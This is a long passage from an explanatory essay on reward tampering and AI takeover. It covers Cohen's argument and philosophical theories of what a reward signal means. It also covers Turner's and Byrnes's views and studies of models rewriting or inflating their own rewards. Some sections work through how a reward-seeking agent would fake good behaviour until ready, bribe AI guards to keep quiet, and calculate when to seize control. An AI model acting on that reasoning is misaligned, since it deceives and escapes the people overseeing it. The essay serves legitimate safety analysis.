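The host of Hear This Idea objected that an agent able to build a comet defence could surely change a line of its own code, and might be expected to do that first because it is so much easier. Cohen replied that this depends on which model the agent has adopted. If the agent models reward as the number the camera records, it has no reason to change its code, because doing so wouldn't change that number.

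If reward is the value in a memory cell, the agent can easily set the cell to its maximum, but this helps only until people notice. The agent would predict that they will shut it down the next day. On this model, the best plan is to edit the cell and also take over, so that people can never overwrite it or run a different program on the computer.

The hosts also suggested that the agent might erase its memory of the times it got no reward, or reprogram itself to believe in the magic box again. Cohen replied that no model that fits the agent's past data predicts more reward from forgetting. Reprogramming its beliefs would make it discard hypotheses it has no reason to discard, one of which might be right. In both cases, the agent would use the model it has before the change to decide whether to make it, so it would not choose to be fooled about its reward.

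This reply seems right for an agent that foresees the shutdown, but not every agent will. An agent that plans six steps ahead could edit its memory cell while its owner watches, and the owner would then switch it off. Cohen thinks tampering would be a poor choice for an agent too weak to take over, since people would shut it off for anything that looked bad. But an agent that plans poorly may tamper anyway, so people may well see some clumsy attempts before they face a capable one.

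### Whether the agent could win

Two further assumptions complete Cohen's argument. The fifth is that an agent with enough kinds of action could probably take over the world, and that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably find a way. The sixth is that such an agent can probably beat a less capable opponent in any winnable game. The game here is over control of the reward and the energy, which people want to keep and the agent wants to take.

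Cohen says on the podcast Hear This Idea that it's pretty clear the abler player would win. That is hard to dispute, but ability helps only if some sequence of moves leads to victory. A chess champion with only a king left cannot win, even against a weak player. Likewise, a brilliant robot that can only reach things in one kitchen has fewer ways to win than a mediocre one with internet access and a bank account.

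Most of the doubt is therefore about the assumption that a takeover is possible. One of the hosts pointed out that large, capable groups of people have tried and failed to take over the world, and Cohen agreed that it is hard. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which appeared in early 2025, grants that AI at that point may not yet have had the intelligence or the opportunities to overpower humanity, but calls it dangerous to rely on this lasting. The failures of human conquerors and the progress of AI don't settle what a much more capable agent could do.

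People might also use other AI systems as guards. Cohen doubts that this would work if the guards are reward-maximising agents too, because they would seize their own rewards if they could. The more advanced agent could offer to secure maximal reward for all of them forever if the guards kept quiet. One of the hosts proposed giving a guard the opposite goal, so that it gains when the other agent fails. Cohen compared this to two people shooting basketballs at the same hoop from opposite sides, in the hope that the balls will collide every time.

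The offer appeals only to guards that have settled on a proximal model and plan far ahead, and they would have to believe a promise from an agent that is deceiving everyone else. A guard that cares only about its next few rewards might prefer whatever reward people give it for raising the alarm.

### When to make the attempt

An agent that could fail has to decide whether to try, and when. Suppose it has 1,000 steps left. Honest work pays 0.6 a step. If it tries to seize its reward and succeeds, it receives 1 at every remaining step, and if it fails, people switch it off and it receives 0. An attempt now has a 70% chance of success. If the agent first works honestly for 100 steps, while it learns more and people come to trust it, the chance rises to 95%. The expected totals are:

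- honest work to the end: 1,000 × 0.6 = 600
- an attempt now: 0.70 × 1,000 = 700
- an attempt after 100 steps: 100 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 900 = 60 + 855 = 915

Waiting loses the agent little reward because it keeps earning in the meantime. It collects 60 from 100 steps of honest work, compared with an expected 70 from an immediate attempt over the same period, so it gives up only 10. To make up for this, the chance of success has to rise from 70% to just over 71%. With a million steps left, a rise of about a thousandth of a percentage point would be enough.

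Waiting longer eventually stops helping, though. If another 100 steps raised the chance of success from 95% to 99%, the total would be 912, slightly less than before. People might also replace the agent or switch it off for reasons of their own. If the chance of this during the first 100 steps is above about 24%, spread evenly over them, the agent does better to try immediately.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) analyses a case in which people shut the agent down with a fixed probability at each step, and the agent can take control permanently by accepting a one-time loss of reward. With a 1% chance of shutdown per step and a discount factor of 0.99, remaining under human control is worth about 50 steps' reward to the agent, and taking control is worth 99 steps' reward minus that loss. The agent should therefore take control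 if the loss is below about 49 steps' reward. It should do so immediately or never, because Saklakov assumes that the attempt always succeeds, so the agent gains nothing by preparing.

When preparation does help, an agent with an unwelcome goal has a reason to behave well until it is ready. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, calls the eventual change of behaviour a treacherous turn and compares it to *King Lear*, in which the king's two older daughters make elaborate speeches about their love for him while he is still deciding how to divide his kingdom. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests that an agent may pursue ordinary reward before a takeover only to avoid suspicion, because it expects so much more reward afterwards. In the example, honest work supplies 60 of the 915 units, and its share shrinks as the horizon grows.

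The owner can't tell from the first 100 steps how her robot interprets its reward. A robot that takes its reward to be about the kitchen washes the dishes, and so does one that takes it to be about the memory cell but is waiting for a better chance of tampering with it successfully. If that chance never rose above 60%, the robot would wash dishes to the end, because an attempt would never yield more expected reward than washing. All these hypotheses predict clean dishes, so 100 clean kitchens don't change the probabilities the owner assigns to them, just as a thousand undisturbed readings of the box didn't change the agent's.

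*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) concludes that testing is unlikely to uncover such tendencies in sufficiently capable agents that plan over long periods. It proposes that governments ban developers from building these agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

A test could still reveal something if the agent mistook it for a real opportunity. Suppose that after 100 steps the owner leaves the robot's computer unguarded, and the robot thinks it will never get another chance. It expects a 95% chance of success if the opportunity is real and certain failure if it is a trap. It should go ahead if it thinks the probability of a trap is below about 37%. If it leaves the computer alone, it may care about the kitchen, or it may have thought a trap was more likely than that.

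## What philosophers say fixes the meaning of a signal

A frog snaps at almost anything small, dark and moving. It usually catches a fly, but it will also snap at a pellet that an experimenter throws past it. Since the 1980s, philosophers have argued about whether the visual state that triggers the snap represents a fly, food, a small dark moving thing, or a pattern on the frog's own retina. In the frog's usual surroundings these occur together, just as a clean kitchen, a satisfied owner and a pressed button usually occur together for the household robot.

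Cohen's terms "distal" and "proximal" come from this debate. Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* divides it into two problems. The horizontal problem, or problem of distal content, is to explain how a state can be about an object in the world when the links in between, such as the image on the retina, cause the state just as much. The vertical problem is to explain which property of the object the state represents, such as being food or being small, dark and moving. The robot faces both problems, because it has to work out whether reward is about the kitchen or the button and, if it is about the kitchen, whether the kitchen has to be clean or only look clean.

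For the owner, a button press means that the kitchen is clean, because she uses it to say so, just as "%" means percent because people use it that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* calls this derived meaning. Thoughts can't all get their meaning this way, because someone would have to interpret them using further thoughts. Philosophers therefore look for something that gives a state its meaning, or content, without an interpreter. Similarly, we can ask what a 1 in the robot's memory cell means to the robot, whatever the owner had in mind.

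### Whatever causes the signal

The simplest theory is that a state represents whatever causes it. Nobody accepts this version, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* uses it to show what a better theory has to achieve. If both flies and pellets trigger a frog's visual state, the state means "fly or pellet", and a frog that swallows a pellet has made no mistake. The theory leaves no room for error, because anything that triggers the state becomes part of its meaning. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, since the content becomes a list joined by "or".

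For the button, the theory implies that a 1 means "clean kitchen, or polite owner, or cat, or damp in the wire", so the cat's press would not be a false report. Electrodes in the brain are a standard example of a cause that a theory should keep out of a state's meaning, so Olds's rats would make a good test case.

One fix is to say that a signal refers only to what causes it under normal conditions. This excludes the electrodes, and probably the cat. It doesn't solve the horizontal problem, because the press and the current also cause the 1 under normal conditions, just as the kitchen does. It is also hard to say which conditions are normal without assuming what the signal refers to. The owner would probably call conditions normal when her presses follow clean kitchens, but that already assumes the signal is about the kitchen.

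### Learning and several routes to one cause

The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to use function to explain how a representation can be wrong. In his strict sense, one state indicates another if, under particular background conditions, the second is certain to hold whenever the first occurs. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door, but it no longer does so if squirrels start ringing it too. A state represents what it has the function of indicating. It can get this function through learning, when the brain starts to use the state to control behaviour because of what it indicates. Like a heart or a fuel gauge, the state can then fail to perform its function.

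Dretske saw a difficulty in the case of some ocean bacteria. They contain tiny magnets that draw them towards magnetic north, and so down into the low-oxygen mud they need. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. Whether the bacteria's magnets are then in error depends on their function. They are if it is to indicate low oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the local magnetic field. The bar magnet plays the same role as the card in Cohen's camera example, and Dretske conceded that the question has no clear answer for a creature with only one way of detecting something. The same problem arises for a robot with one button and one wire.

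His solution requires a creature with several ways of detecting the same thing. In Garson's example, a kangaroo rat recognises rattlesnakes by sight or by sound, and either produces the same internal alarm. The alarm can't be about the sight alone or the sound alone, since either can set it off. The snake is what the two routes have in common. The rat can also learn new signs, such as a smell, so the alarm can't mean a fixed list of signs like "snake-like sight or snake-like sound".

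The robot's owner could try this by also praising it aloud or tapping a thumbs-up on her phone, with a program that turns each of these into a 1. But all three routes start with her approval, so on Dretske's account a 1 is about her approval. To make it about the kitchen, the designers would need a route that bypasses her, such as a dirt sensor in the floor. All the routes also end in the same memory cell. Dretske would not count the cell as something the signal could be about, since the cell does the representing. A robot that knows about its own computer can still consider the hypothesis that its reward depends on the cell, and adding more routes gives it no evidence against that.

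Barry Loewer objected to Dretske that learning ends at death, so the list of signs an animal has used is complete after all. Garson answers that the species has a mechanism whose function is to respond to whatever signs the animal happens to pick up, but none whose function is to respond to that particular list.

Buckner's *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* raises an objection that is harder to answer, because it concerns learning itself. If indication requires a perfect correlation, almost nothing that animals learn will qualify, since they make mistakes throughout training. If a looser correlation is enough, a single brain state will indicate too many things. A bird's brain state may correlate to differing degrees with houseflies, flies, prey and small dark specks, and reinforcement learning is sensitive only to how well each of these correlates with reward.

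Buckner proposes that what a state is about depends on later learning rather than on the past. The state is about whatever the learner comes to track better as it corrects its prediction errors. This might suit a bird learning to recognise prey. For a robot learning to predict the next 1, it seems to favour causes nearer the signal, because predictions based on the kitchen fail whenever the cat steps on the button, and correcting them makes the robot better at tracking the button.

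### Whoever uses the signal

Ruth Millikan explains a signal's meaning through the system that uses it, which she calls the signal's consumer. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive for cover. The splash means danger because diving helped earlier beavers only when there was danger nearby. Likewise, the frog's visual state means food, rather than an image on the retina, because snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when they caught something nourishing.

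Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, turns this idea into a rule for what a signal represents. If a consumer responds to a signal R with behaviour B, and the consumer's biological purpose is to achieve an end E, then R represents C, the condition under which B will bring about E. Vervet monkeys look up when they hear one of their alarm calls, which helps them survive if an eagle is overhead. The call therefore means "eagle", even if clouds and aeroplanes set off most of the calls.

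In the robot, the consumer of a 1 is the learning algorithm, and B is making the robot more likely to repeat what it just did. The meaning then depends on E. If the manufacturer kept this algorithm because it led to clean kitchens, a 1 means that the last action helped to clean the kitchen. If the manufacturer kept it because satisfied owners buy more robots, a 1 means that the action satisfied the owner. (Strictly, both of these are derived meanings, since they depend on what the manufacturer wanted.)

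*Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* (Pain and Mann, 2024) counts learning itself as a kind of selection, which leads to a different answer. A rat's habit of pressing a lever wins out over its other habits because food followed earlier presses. Likewise, the robot's habits have survived because 1s followed them. The goal is then more 1s, and a 1 means "that action produces 1s". This would be false after the cat pressed the button, which had nothing to do with the robot's action, but true after the robot pressed it with a broom handle.

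A common objection is that Millikan's conditions include too much. Snapping at a fly helped the frog's ancestors only if the fly carried no disease and no crow was nearby, yet it seems odd to say that a frog's visual state represents the absence of crows. Snapping also helped only when light from the fly reached the retina, so it is unclear whether the theory excludes nearer links in the causal chain, such as that light.

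Pietroski makes a different objection with a story about the kimu, animals that are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. These kimu enjoy seeing red, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to look at something red, such as the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the brain state means "no snorf here", since that is the condition under which climbing helped. But if someone plants a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu will approach it. Pietroski thinks it much more natural to say that the kimu see red and know nothing about snorf. Millikan accepts that the brain state means "no snorf here" and keeps the theory.

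Papineau extends this account to desires, whose purposes are the results they were selected for producing. One problem is that people may want sex without wanting babies, even though the desire for sex evolved because it led to babies. Another is that a desire nobody has had before has no history to give it content, unless it gets its content from older parts. A robot's first plan to press the button with a broom handle would also have to get its content that way.

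### What the sensor responds to

Karen Neander also appeals to evolutionary history, but looks at the system that produces the signal. A frog's eye can't detect nutrition, so natural selection can't have favoured it for responding to nutrition. It favoured a response to small, dark, moving things, so the frog's signal represents those. In the same way, the kimu's brain state represents red. Neander argues that these states don't represent patterns on the retina, because the visual system responds to retinal patterns as a means of responding to objects, and not the other way round.

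The robot's wiring has a similar order. The memory cell responds to the button by responding to the current, and to the owner's verdict on the kitchen by responding to the button. The chain extends to the kitchen itself, but the owner can react only to what she sees. On Neander's theory, a 1 therefore seems to mean that the kitchen looks clean. If the robot sweeps the dirt under the rug and she presses the button, the signal would then be true.

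Garson reports Schulte's objection that this reasoning can go too far. Imagine an insect that turns red whenever it eats potassium, and toads that evolved to snap at red insects because they need potassium. The toad responds to red as a means of responding to potassium, so its visual state should represent potassium, the sort of hidden property that Neander wanted to exclude. The owner likewise uses the look of the kitchen to judge whether it is clean, so by the same reasoning a 1 would again mean "the kitchen is clean".

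### Signals about expectations

The brain also has a signal for the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got. Neuroscientists call this a reward prediction error, and temporal-difference learning uses the same quantity. The blog post *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014) describes the best-known evidence. Monkeys learned that a squirt of juice would come about a second after a sound or a flash. Their dopamine neurons then fired at the cue and did not respond to the juice. When juice came without the cue, the neurons fired at the juice, and when the cue came without juice, their firing dropped at the moment the juice was due. If dopamine simply signalled pleasure, the neurons should have responded to the juice every time.

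The post explains a paper of the same title, in which Shea (2012) argues that prediction errors represent other representations. A remark about a price tag counts as metarepresentation only if it concerns what the tag represents, such as that the price has gone up since last week, and not just the tag itself, such as that it came from a dot-matrix printer. A prediction error qualifies because whether it is correct depends on what the animal's expectation represented.

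On Shea's account, the error is both a report and an instruction. If the robot expects a reward of 0.6 from washing up and receives 1, the error of 0.4 means that the expectation was 0.4 too low and that the learning algorithm should raise it. An algorithm that corrects a tenth of each error would raise the expectation to 0.64.

This gives the error signal a fairly definite meaning, but that meaning doesn't include anything about the kitchen. After the cat's press, an error of 0.4 is correct because the robot expected 0.6 and received 1. What the expected reward is about remains open, and the blog post calls this less clear than Shea's own conclusion. Pain and Mann extend the argument to prediction errors about anything, if the brain works by constantly predicting its input, which they don't regard as settled.

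The error signal is also a simple example of a signal that an agent learns from but doesn't pursue. When a monkey fully expects juice, getting it produces no error, but the monkey may still want the juice. An agent that tried to maximise its prediction errors would do best to keep its expectations low.

### Reward as evidence of something else

In ordinary reinforcement learning, reward is both the agent's training signal and its goal. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, a talk at a symposium on philosophy and reinforcement learning, De Font-Reaulx (2026) argues that these two roles are separate in people and other animals, and rejects two common views of what reward is.

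One view is that reward consists of innate signals, set off by things like food, sex and injury. On this view, science and love would be worth pursuing only as ways to get more of those signals, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that produced them. People regard similar behaviour, such as compulsive scrolling, as a problem and can sometimes resist it when they think about it.

The other view is that reward consists of achieving goals that people acquire, such as proving a theorem or seeing their children flourish. Haas mentions a version in which reward measures how close someone is to a goal like getting married or going to graduate school. De Font-Reaulx objects that people presumably acquire such goals by learning, and learning already requires something to aim at. It is also hard to see how proving a theorem could play the same role in the mind as a simple signal set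 off by calories.

De Font-Reaulx proposes instead that reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity called basic value, which the mind tries to maximise. The model for this is perception, in which light from a distant object produces a signal on the retina and the brain uses it to estimate how far away the object is. The estimate is about the distance, not the retina. In the same way, food produces a reward signal, and the brain uses it to estimate how valuable the food is. Other information can also change the estimate. Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories, although the taste hasn't changed.

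A hidden parameter θ determines the basic value u_θ(s, a, s′) of a step in which action a leads from state s to state s′. The agent never observes θ, but it receives signals whose probabilities depend on θ. It uses these to update its beliefs about θ by Bayes' rule, and chooses the actions with the highest expected basic value.

According to de Font-Reaulx, a rational agent of this kind doesn't wirehead, because it would be deliberately producing misleading evidence about its own goal. Once it knows where a manufactured signal comes from, it can discount the signal as people discount an optical illusion. Suppose the robot gives odds of 10 to 1 that basic value depends on the kitchen and not on the button, and then presses the button with a broom handle. If it knows that the wiring delivers a 1 after any press, the 1 is equally probable under both hypotheses, so the odds stay at 10 to 1. Cohen's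 agent, by contrast, changed its mind after one card because its hypotheses were about what the signal would do.

The robot is safe here only because it knows what the wiring does and already favours the kitchen. Olds's rats knew nothing about electrodes, and a rat that took the current as evidence of something valuable would have had good reason to seek more of it. An agent that started with odds of 10 to 1 in favour of the button would press it just as rationally.

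Learning also fails if the signals are systematically misleading. Under some standard assumptions, it succeeds if the signal equals basic value on average. Suppose a salad is worth 0.8 and a cake 0.2. If the signals scatter evenly around those values, the errors cancel over many meals. But if the signal tracks sugar, and averages 0.3 for salad and 0.9 for cake, a learner that trusts it will only become more confident over a thousand meals that cake is better. De Font-Reaulx uses the same case, with healthy eating as the goal and sugar as the signal. The learner can't discover the bias by eating more meals, so the correction has to come from another source, such as the label on the doughnut.

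It is not always clear what should count as a correction. A forum post responds to the idea that *reward is the evidence from which we learn about our values* with the example of a sadist who feels good when he hurts people but avoids it because he doesn't endorse it. Intuitively, his refusal reflects his values better than his pleasure does. Someone who treats reward as evidence can say that the sadist discounts the pleasure, but then has to explain what evidence outweighs it.

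De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as the quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size. Nothing in the world has to correspond to it. For example, Kurt, an imaginary man, could devote his life to holiness even if holiness did not exist. But the definition also allows an agent's basic value to be the signal itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning is this special case, so whether an agent will wirehead depends on whether its basic value is the signal or something else.

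### What a signal means and what a plan maximises

To predict what the robot will do, its owner needs to know which number its planner maximizes, and she might not know this even if she knows exactly what a 1 means.

Suppose everyone agrees that a 1 means the robot's last action helped to clean the kitchen. The robot compares two plans for the next 100 steps, and predicts that cleaning will bring 60 presses and using the broom handle 100. If its planner maximises the expected number of 1s, it chooses the broom handle. All 100 signals will then be false, but whether a signal is true plays no part in the calculation. The robot might even know what the signals mean, just as a student who buys exam answers knows what a good grade is supposed to mean.

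Donald Davidson imagined particles colliding by chance to form Swampman, an exact physical copy of him that talks and acts just as he would. On theories that base content on a history of selection, Swampman's brain states have no content, because he has no such history. Many people take this as an objection to those theories. But Swampman behaves the same way whichever side is right. Similarly, if a robot came together by accident in a junkyard with the same program and memory as the household robot, it would reach for the broom handle if the household robot would.

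Behaviour can also change while the meaning of the signal stays the same. A technician could replace the robot's planner with one that counts predicted clean dishes instead of predicted 1s. The robot would then leave the button alone, although the wire, the memory cell and their history would be unchanged. In de Font-Reaulx's agent, meaning and behaviour are connected because the planner pursues whatever the agent believes its signals are evidence of. Someone has to build that connection, or evolution has to produce it.

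Some philosophers would resist separating meaning from behaviour in this way, because they think we say what a state represents in order to make sense of what someone does. Price defends Millikan's reading of the kimu on these grounds, arguing that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than looking at something red. By the same reasoning, if a robot reached for the broom handle, its owner would have grounds to say that its reward had been about the button all along. But she would have those grounds only after finding out what the robot would do, so the signal's meaning could not have helped her predict it.

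## Whether agents trained by reward come to aim at the signal

The robot that drugs its owner chooses plans by predicting how many 1s each would bring. A developer can instead start with a neural network that turns camera images into actions, let it act, and adjust it after each reward so that it becomes more likely to do the same thing again. This network doesn't have to predict the reward or even receive it as an input. Knowing that a network was trained this way therefore isn't enough to know what it pursues, if anything.

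In 2022 Alex Turner, whose doctorate was on the theory of reinforcement learning, argued that agents trained by reward generally won't come to pursue it. One of the hosts of Hear This Idea made the same objection to Cohen, comparing training to dog breeding. Someone picks the dog that does best at a task from a litter of ten, breeds from it, and repeats this for generations. The dogs get better at the task, but none has ever received a treat for it, so there is no reason to expect them to raid the cupboard for treats.

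### What a reward changes

Turner's argument is mainly about policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest, the adjustment after an action is

Δθ = α (R − b) ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ is the network's settings, and π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in situation s. The last term is the direction of change in the settings that makes that action more probable. R is the reward, b is a baseline such as the recent average reward, and α sets the size of the step. The reward only scales the adjustment. An action becomes more probable if it brings more reward than the baseline, and less probable if it brings less.

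Suppose the household robot has a 50% chance of washing up, a 49.9% chance of standing still, and a 0.1% chance of pressing its own button with a broom handle. It keeps an adjustable score for each action, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The baseline is 0.5 and α is 1. The robot washes up, its owner presses the button, and R is 1. A single adjustment raises the probability of washing up to about 62% and lowers the probability of using the broom to 0.097%. If the robot had used the broom and received a 1, the probability of using it again would have risen to about 0.21%.

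A real network uses the same settings for many actions, so a reward for one action also affects what the network does elsewhere. To explain how these effects spread, Turner describes a person who presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. Just before each press, the robot's network has been processing information about the trash, the bin and its own arm, so he claims that the reward strengthens the computations that do this. Later the robot learns that the button causes the reward. Turner suggests replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater" and then asking why the robot would seize the button. Pressing it would make the robot more inclined to press it again, but its training hasn't given it the goal of causing that change.

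A robot that wants trash in bins has a reason to leave its reward button alone, because it can predict that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and lets the trash pile up. Turner thinks most people who know what cocaine does avoid it for roughly the same reason. He would keep the button away from the robot until it can make this prediction, just as parents keep cocaine away from babies.

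Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm ends up with the policy that earns the most reward, but only if the agent explores very thoroughly. Turner points out that a robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. Another argument for reward-seeking is that training keeps whatever earns a lot of reward, so the trained agent must aim at reward. Turner replies that evolution kept whatever spread its genes, yet it produced people who mostly want other things. Also, if an agent gets reward only when it reaches the goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training equally favours agents that seek reward, the goal or red things.

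The ambiguity of the box and the camera also arises in training, where it affects what an agent comes to aim at instead of what it believes. It counts equally against being sure that training produces reward-seekers and being sure that it doesn't. Turner's case for expecting the agent to aim at binned trash instead of the reward signal depends on which computations were active when the rewards arrived.

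### An agent that has to find out what its task is

Cohen replied with his example of an agent that keeps being put into unfamiliar video games. Its goal can't be fixed in advance, because each game has a different one, so it has to take something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be doing. For Cohen, "reward" need only mean this kind of evidence. The evidence reaches the agent through a physical channel, as the box's number did, so the agent could tamper with it.

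The same applies to a chatbot whose user occasionally says "perfect, that's great". If the chatbot uses such remarks to learn what the user wants, it has to treat them as information about its goal, and it could get more of them by controlling what its microphone picks up.

A well-known kind of example from research on learning to learn shows how a policy-gradient method can produce an agent like this. A network chooses between two levers, and the left one pays out more often. If the network receives no input, it learns to pull the left lever and keeps pulling it after someone swaps the levers. It has only acquired a habit, as Turner's argument suggests. A second network has a memory and is trained with its past rewards as input, while the levers swap from time to time. When the payouts stop, this network pulls the wrong lever a few more times and then changes to the other, even though its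 weights are now fixed.

Bayes' rule shows why a few failures are enough to justify switching levers. Suppose the good lever gives reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and the chance that the levers have just been swapped starts at 1 in 1,000. A failure is four times as likely on the bad lever, so each one multiplies the odds of a swap by four. Five failures in a row raise the odds from 1:999 to 1,024:999, which makes a swap more likely than not, so the other lever is now the better choice. The training method contains no model of the levers, but the network it produces acts as if it had one and used it to get reward.

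So the method alone doesn't decide the matter. It also matters whether the agent can observe its reward, or some sign of it, and whether the tasks vary enough for this to be useful. Turner allowed for something like this in 2022. If an agent trains on everything from mazes to sonnets, he wrote, each task strengthens only its own skills, while thoughts about reward could gain strength from all of them. (He added that the rewarded activities gain just as much.)

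Cohen also asked whether a system could get far more reward than any person without trying to. The point is less convincing for a single task, since a robot that is superb at binning trash will collect plenty of reward just by wanting trash in bins. Cohen accepts that narrow training can have this result. He would say that a chess program believes reward comes from winning, while others would say that it just wants to win, and he thinks the two descriptions mean the same thing. He prefers his own because it shows how strongly such a program must be biased towards the distal model. On this reading, much of the disagreement is over his third assumption, that advanced agents will have no large bias of this kind.

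Cohen finds the comparison with evolution less convincing than Turner does, because evolution is slow and selects only through real births. Sperm banks are too recent for it to have produced men who are eager to donate. A training algorithm with a good world model could simulate a world with sperm banks, test the policy there, and correct it in advance. This is a good answer for algorithms that train on simulated situations, but a policy-gradient method without a world model, like evolution, can't correct the policy until the situation actually comes up.

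### The button or the wire

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, takes a position between these two. He thinks the human brain learns by reinforcement, and expects an agent to attach value to whatever salient event came just before the reward. For the household robot, that event is the button press, so it would want the button pressed and would not care about the kitchen or the current in the wire.

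Byrnes's agent knows about wires, and may even wire up other buttons for its own projects. But it values the pressing of the real button above everything else. Cutting into the wall to short the wire would destroy what it values, and would also change the agent so that it no longer cared about the button. Byrnes stresses that this preference is not a false belief, so learning more about electricity wouldn't correct it.

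One objection is that an agent would need just the right level of intelligence to aim at the button. A very simple agent might be satisfied by videos of the button being pressed. A somewhat smarter one would want the real button pressed, and a slightly smarter one would notice the wire behind it.

Byrnes argues persuasively that an agent that keeps learning would watch the video, receive no reward and lose interest, like someone with depression who puts on her favourite jazz, feels nothing and turns it off. Experience wouldn't put the agent off shorting the wire, though, because that does produce a reward. An agent that hasn't tried it is protected because it judges the plan by the values it already has, and Byrnes doesn't think that people get hooked on a drug just by understanding how it works. But he agrees that wireheading is an attractor, meaning that an agent that tried it once would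 want to do it again.

Accidents could therefore undermine this protection, and how quickly depends on the kind of agent. Suppose the robot learns by habit, and each reward moves its estimate of an action's value a tenth of the way to 1. After 20 presses, it values a press at about 0.88. If damp then shorts the wire once and the robot receives a 1, it values a short at only 0.1, and it would take 19 more accidents for the two values to be equal. A planner that maximises predicted 1s could learn all it needs from the first accident, namely that a short produces a 1.

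Critics also say that Byrnes draws the wrong lesson from people. Perhaps people avoid cocaine because evolution gave them an attachment to the real world, not because of anything they learned from reward. If so, an agent that learns only from reward would lack that attachment. The human evidence is also mixed, since people who avoid cocaine still overeat food that manufacturers designed to be more rewarding than anything their ancestors ate.

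If Byrnes is right, the owner gains less than she might hope, because a robot that wants the button pressed will still try to press it with the broom handle.

### What a language model knows before its first reward

Turner has since withdrawn one of his arguments. He had reasoned that reward would have to become an agent's main goal early in training, before the agent knew that reward existed. People, similarly, come to love their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system. But developers usually train a language model on a huge amount of text before using reward, and that text includes discussion of rewards, graders and machines that seize their own reward buttons. A thought such as "this should score well" can therefore occur to the model from the start of reward training, and the first rewards can strengthen it along with the model's other thoughts.

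He gives two more reasons why he now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he thought in 2022. A model that has read many stories about clever AIs obsessed with reward may come to see itself as one of them. It also seems easy to deliberately make a language model prioritise reward, perhaps just by telling it to. He still thinks that nothing in the definition of reinforcement learning makes reward the agent's goal, and he doesn't expect ordinary training to produce an agent that cares mainly about the signal.

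Turner thinks the cheating people have observed in recent models is nearly all specification gaming, though many took its frequency as proof that he had been wrong. He says the term "reward hacking" covers two different things. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended solution, such as writing the expected answers into its program to pass the tests. A reward optimiser aims at the reward number itself, so it would overwrite the reward function or search for whatever input maximises the function's output.

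A model's written reasoning isn't enough to show whether it aims at the reward signal. When a model writes "to get higher reward, I should do X", it may mean "to do well". It may be repeating how AIs talk in the texts it was trained on, or it may want high reward because this serves some other goal. The sentence expresses a desire for reward itself only if none of these explanations holds.

### Systems that could set their own reward

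*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), by Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, is the best-known test of whether a language model would rewrite its own reward function. The researchers trained a version of Anthropic's Claude on a series of tasks that it could game, then gave it access to the program that computed its reward. By Turner's count, the model changed the function in 8 of about 33,000 trials. The study is unusual in having found real tampering. But the tampering was rare even though the training was meant to encourage it, and Turner takes the result as support for his view.

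Tampering was much easier for the small language models that Africa and Ting rewarded with the grades the models gave themselves. The researchers trained two models with REINFORCE for 500 rounds on single-digit sums, one-sentence news summaries and judging film reviews. For comparison, they had the models grade themselves while an outside measure set the reward, because models may overrate themselves even when they gain nothing by it.

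At least on summaries, the models inflated their own grades more when those grades were their reward. The average grade exceeded the model's accuracy by about 0.55 when the grade had no effect and by about 0.92 when it was the reward, so roughly 0.37 of the inflation came from giving the model control of its reward. On film reviews, where right and wrong are clearer, the inflation with control was only about 0.20. One of the models, Mistral-7B, still got about 75% of its arithmetic problems right while inflating its grades.

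Turner's account of reinforcement explains this result without assuming that the model wants reward. The model writes the grade as part of its output, and high grades brought high rewards, so training made high grades more probable. A good summary earned no more than a bad one unless the model graded it higher, so training put little pressure on the model to write better summaries. The experiment shows that training will move a model towards the signal when the model can seize it through its ordinary outputs. It doesn't show that the model understood where its reward came from, or that it would look for another way to raise it.

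Metoyer's agents, which could reset their simulated needs instead of opening a door, looked like a clear case of wireheading. Each agent had three needs, all starting at 0.5. Its "drive" was the sum of their squares, initially 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, and its reward for each step was the amount by which the drive fell. Over a whole attempt, these rewards add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, so an agent could earn at most 0.75 by relieving its needs.

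When Metoyer replayed the trained agents, they typically earned a total of about 0.7, while the best routes through the door earned at least 1.46. The agents didn't spend most of their steps resetting their needs either. They did so on about 6% or 10% of steps when needs grew slowly and 19% or 27% when needs grew faster, compared with 14% for an agent choosing at random among its seven actions. Metoyer cautiously concludes that the learning algorithm failed to learn the task, not that it learned to tamper.

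The suggested explanation, which Metoyer has not tested, is that random behaviour already keeps the needs low and collects most of the 0.75. The frequent small rewards from resetting may then drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal. The agents therefore pursued neither the signal nor the task in any clear sense. This supports Turner's view that a trained agent needn't maximise its reward, but it is still a problem for designers because the resettable signal interfered with learning the task. In one comparison, 11 of 20 agents learned the task when it was their only source of reward. Adding a satisfaction signal that the agents could reset cut this to 1 of 20, while adding the same signal without the reset action raised it to all 20.

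### Boats, tomatoes and an absent supervisor

In 2017 researchers at DeepMind published a set of small grid games, each designed around one safety problem. Some have two scores, an observed reward and a hidden score for what the designers wanted. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the games into text and had language models play them. The models saw the grid and a list of possible moves, but no description of the goal.

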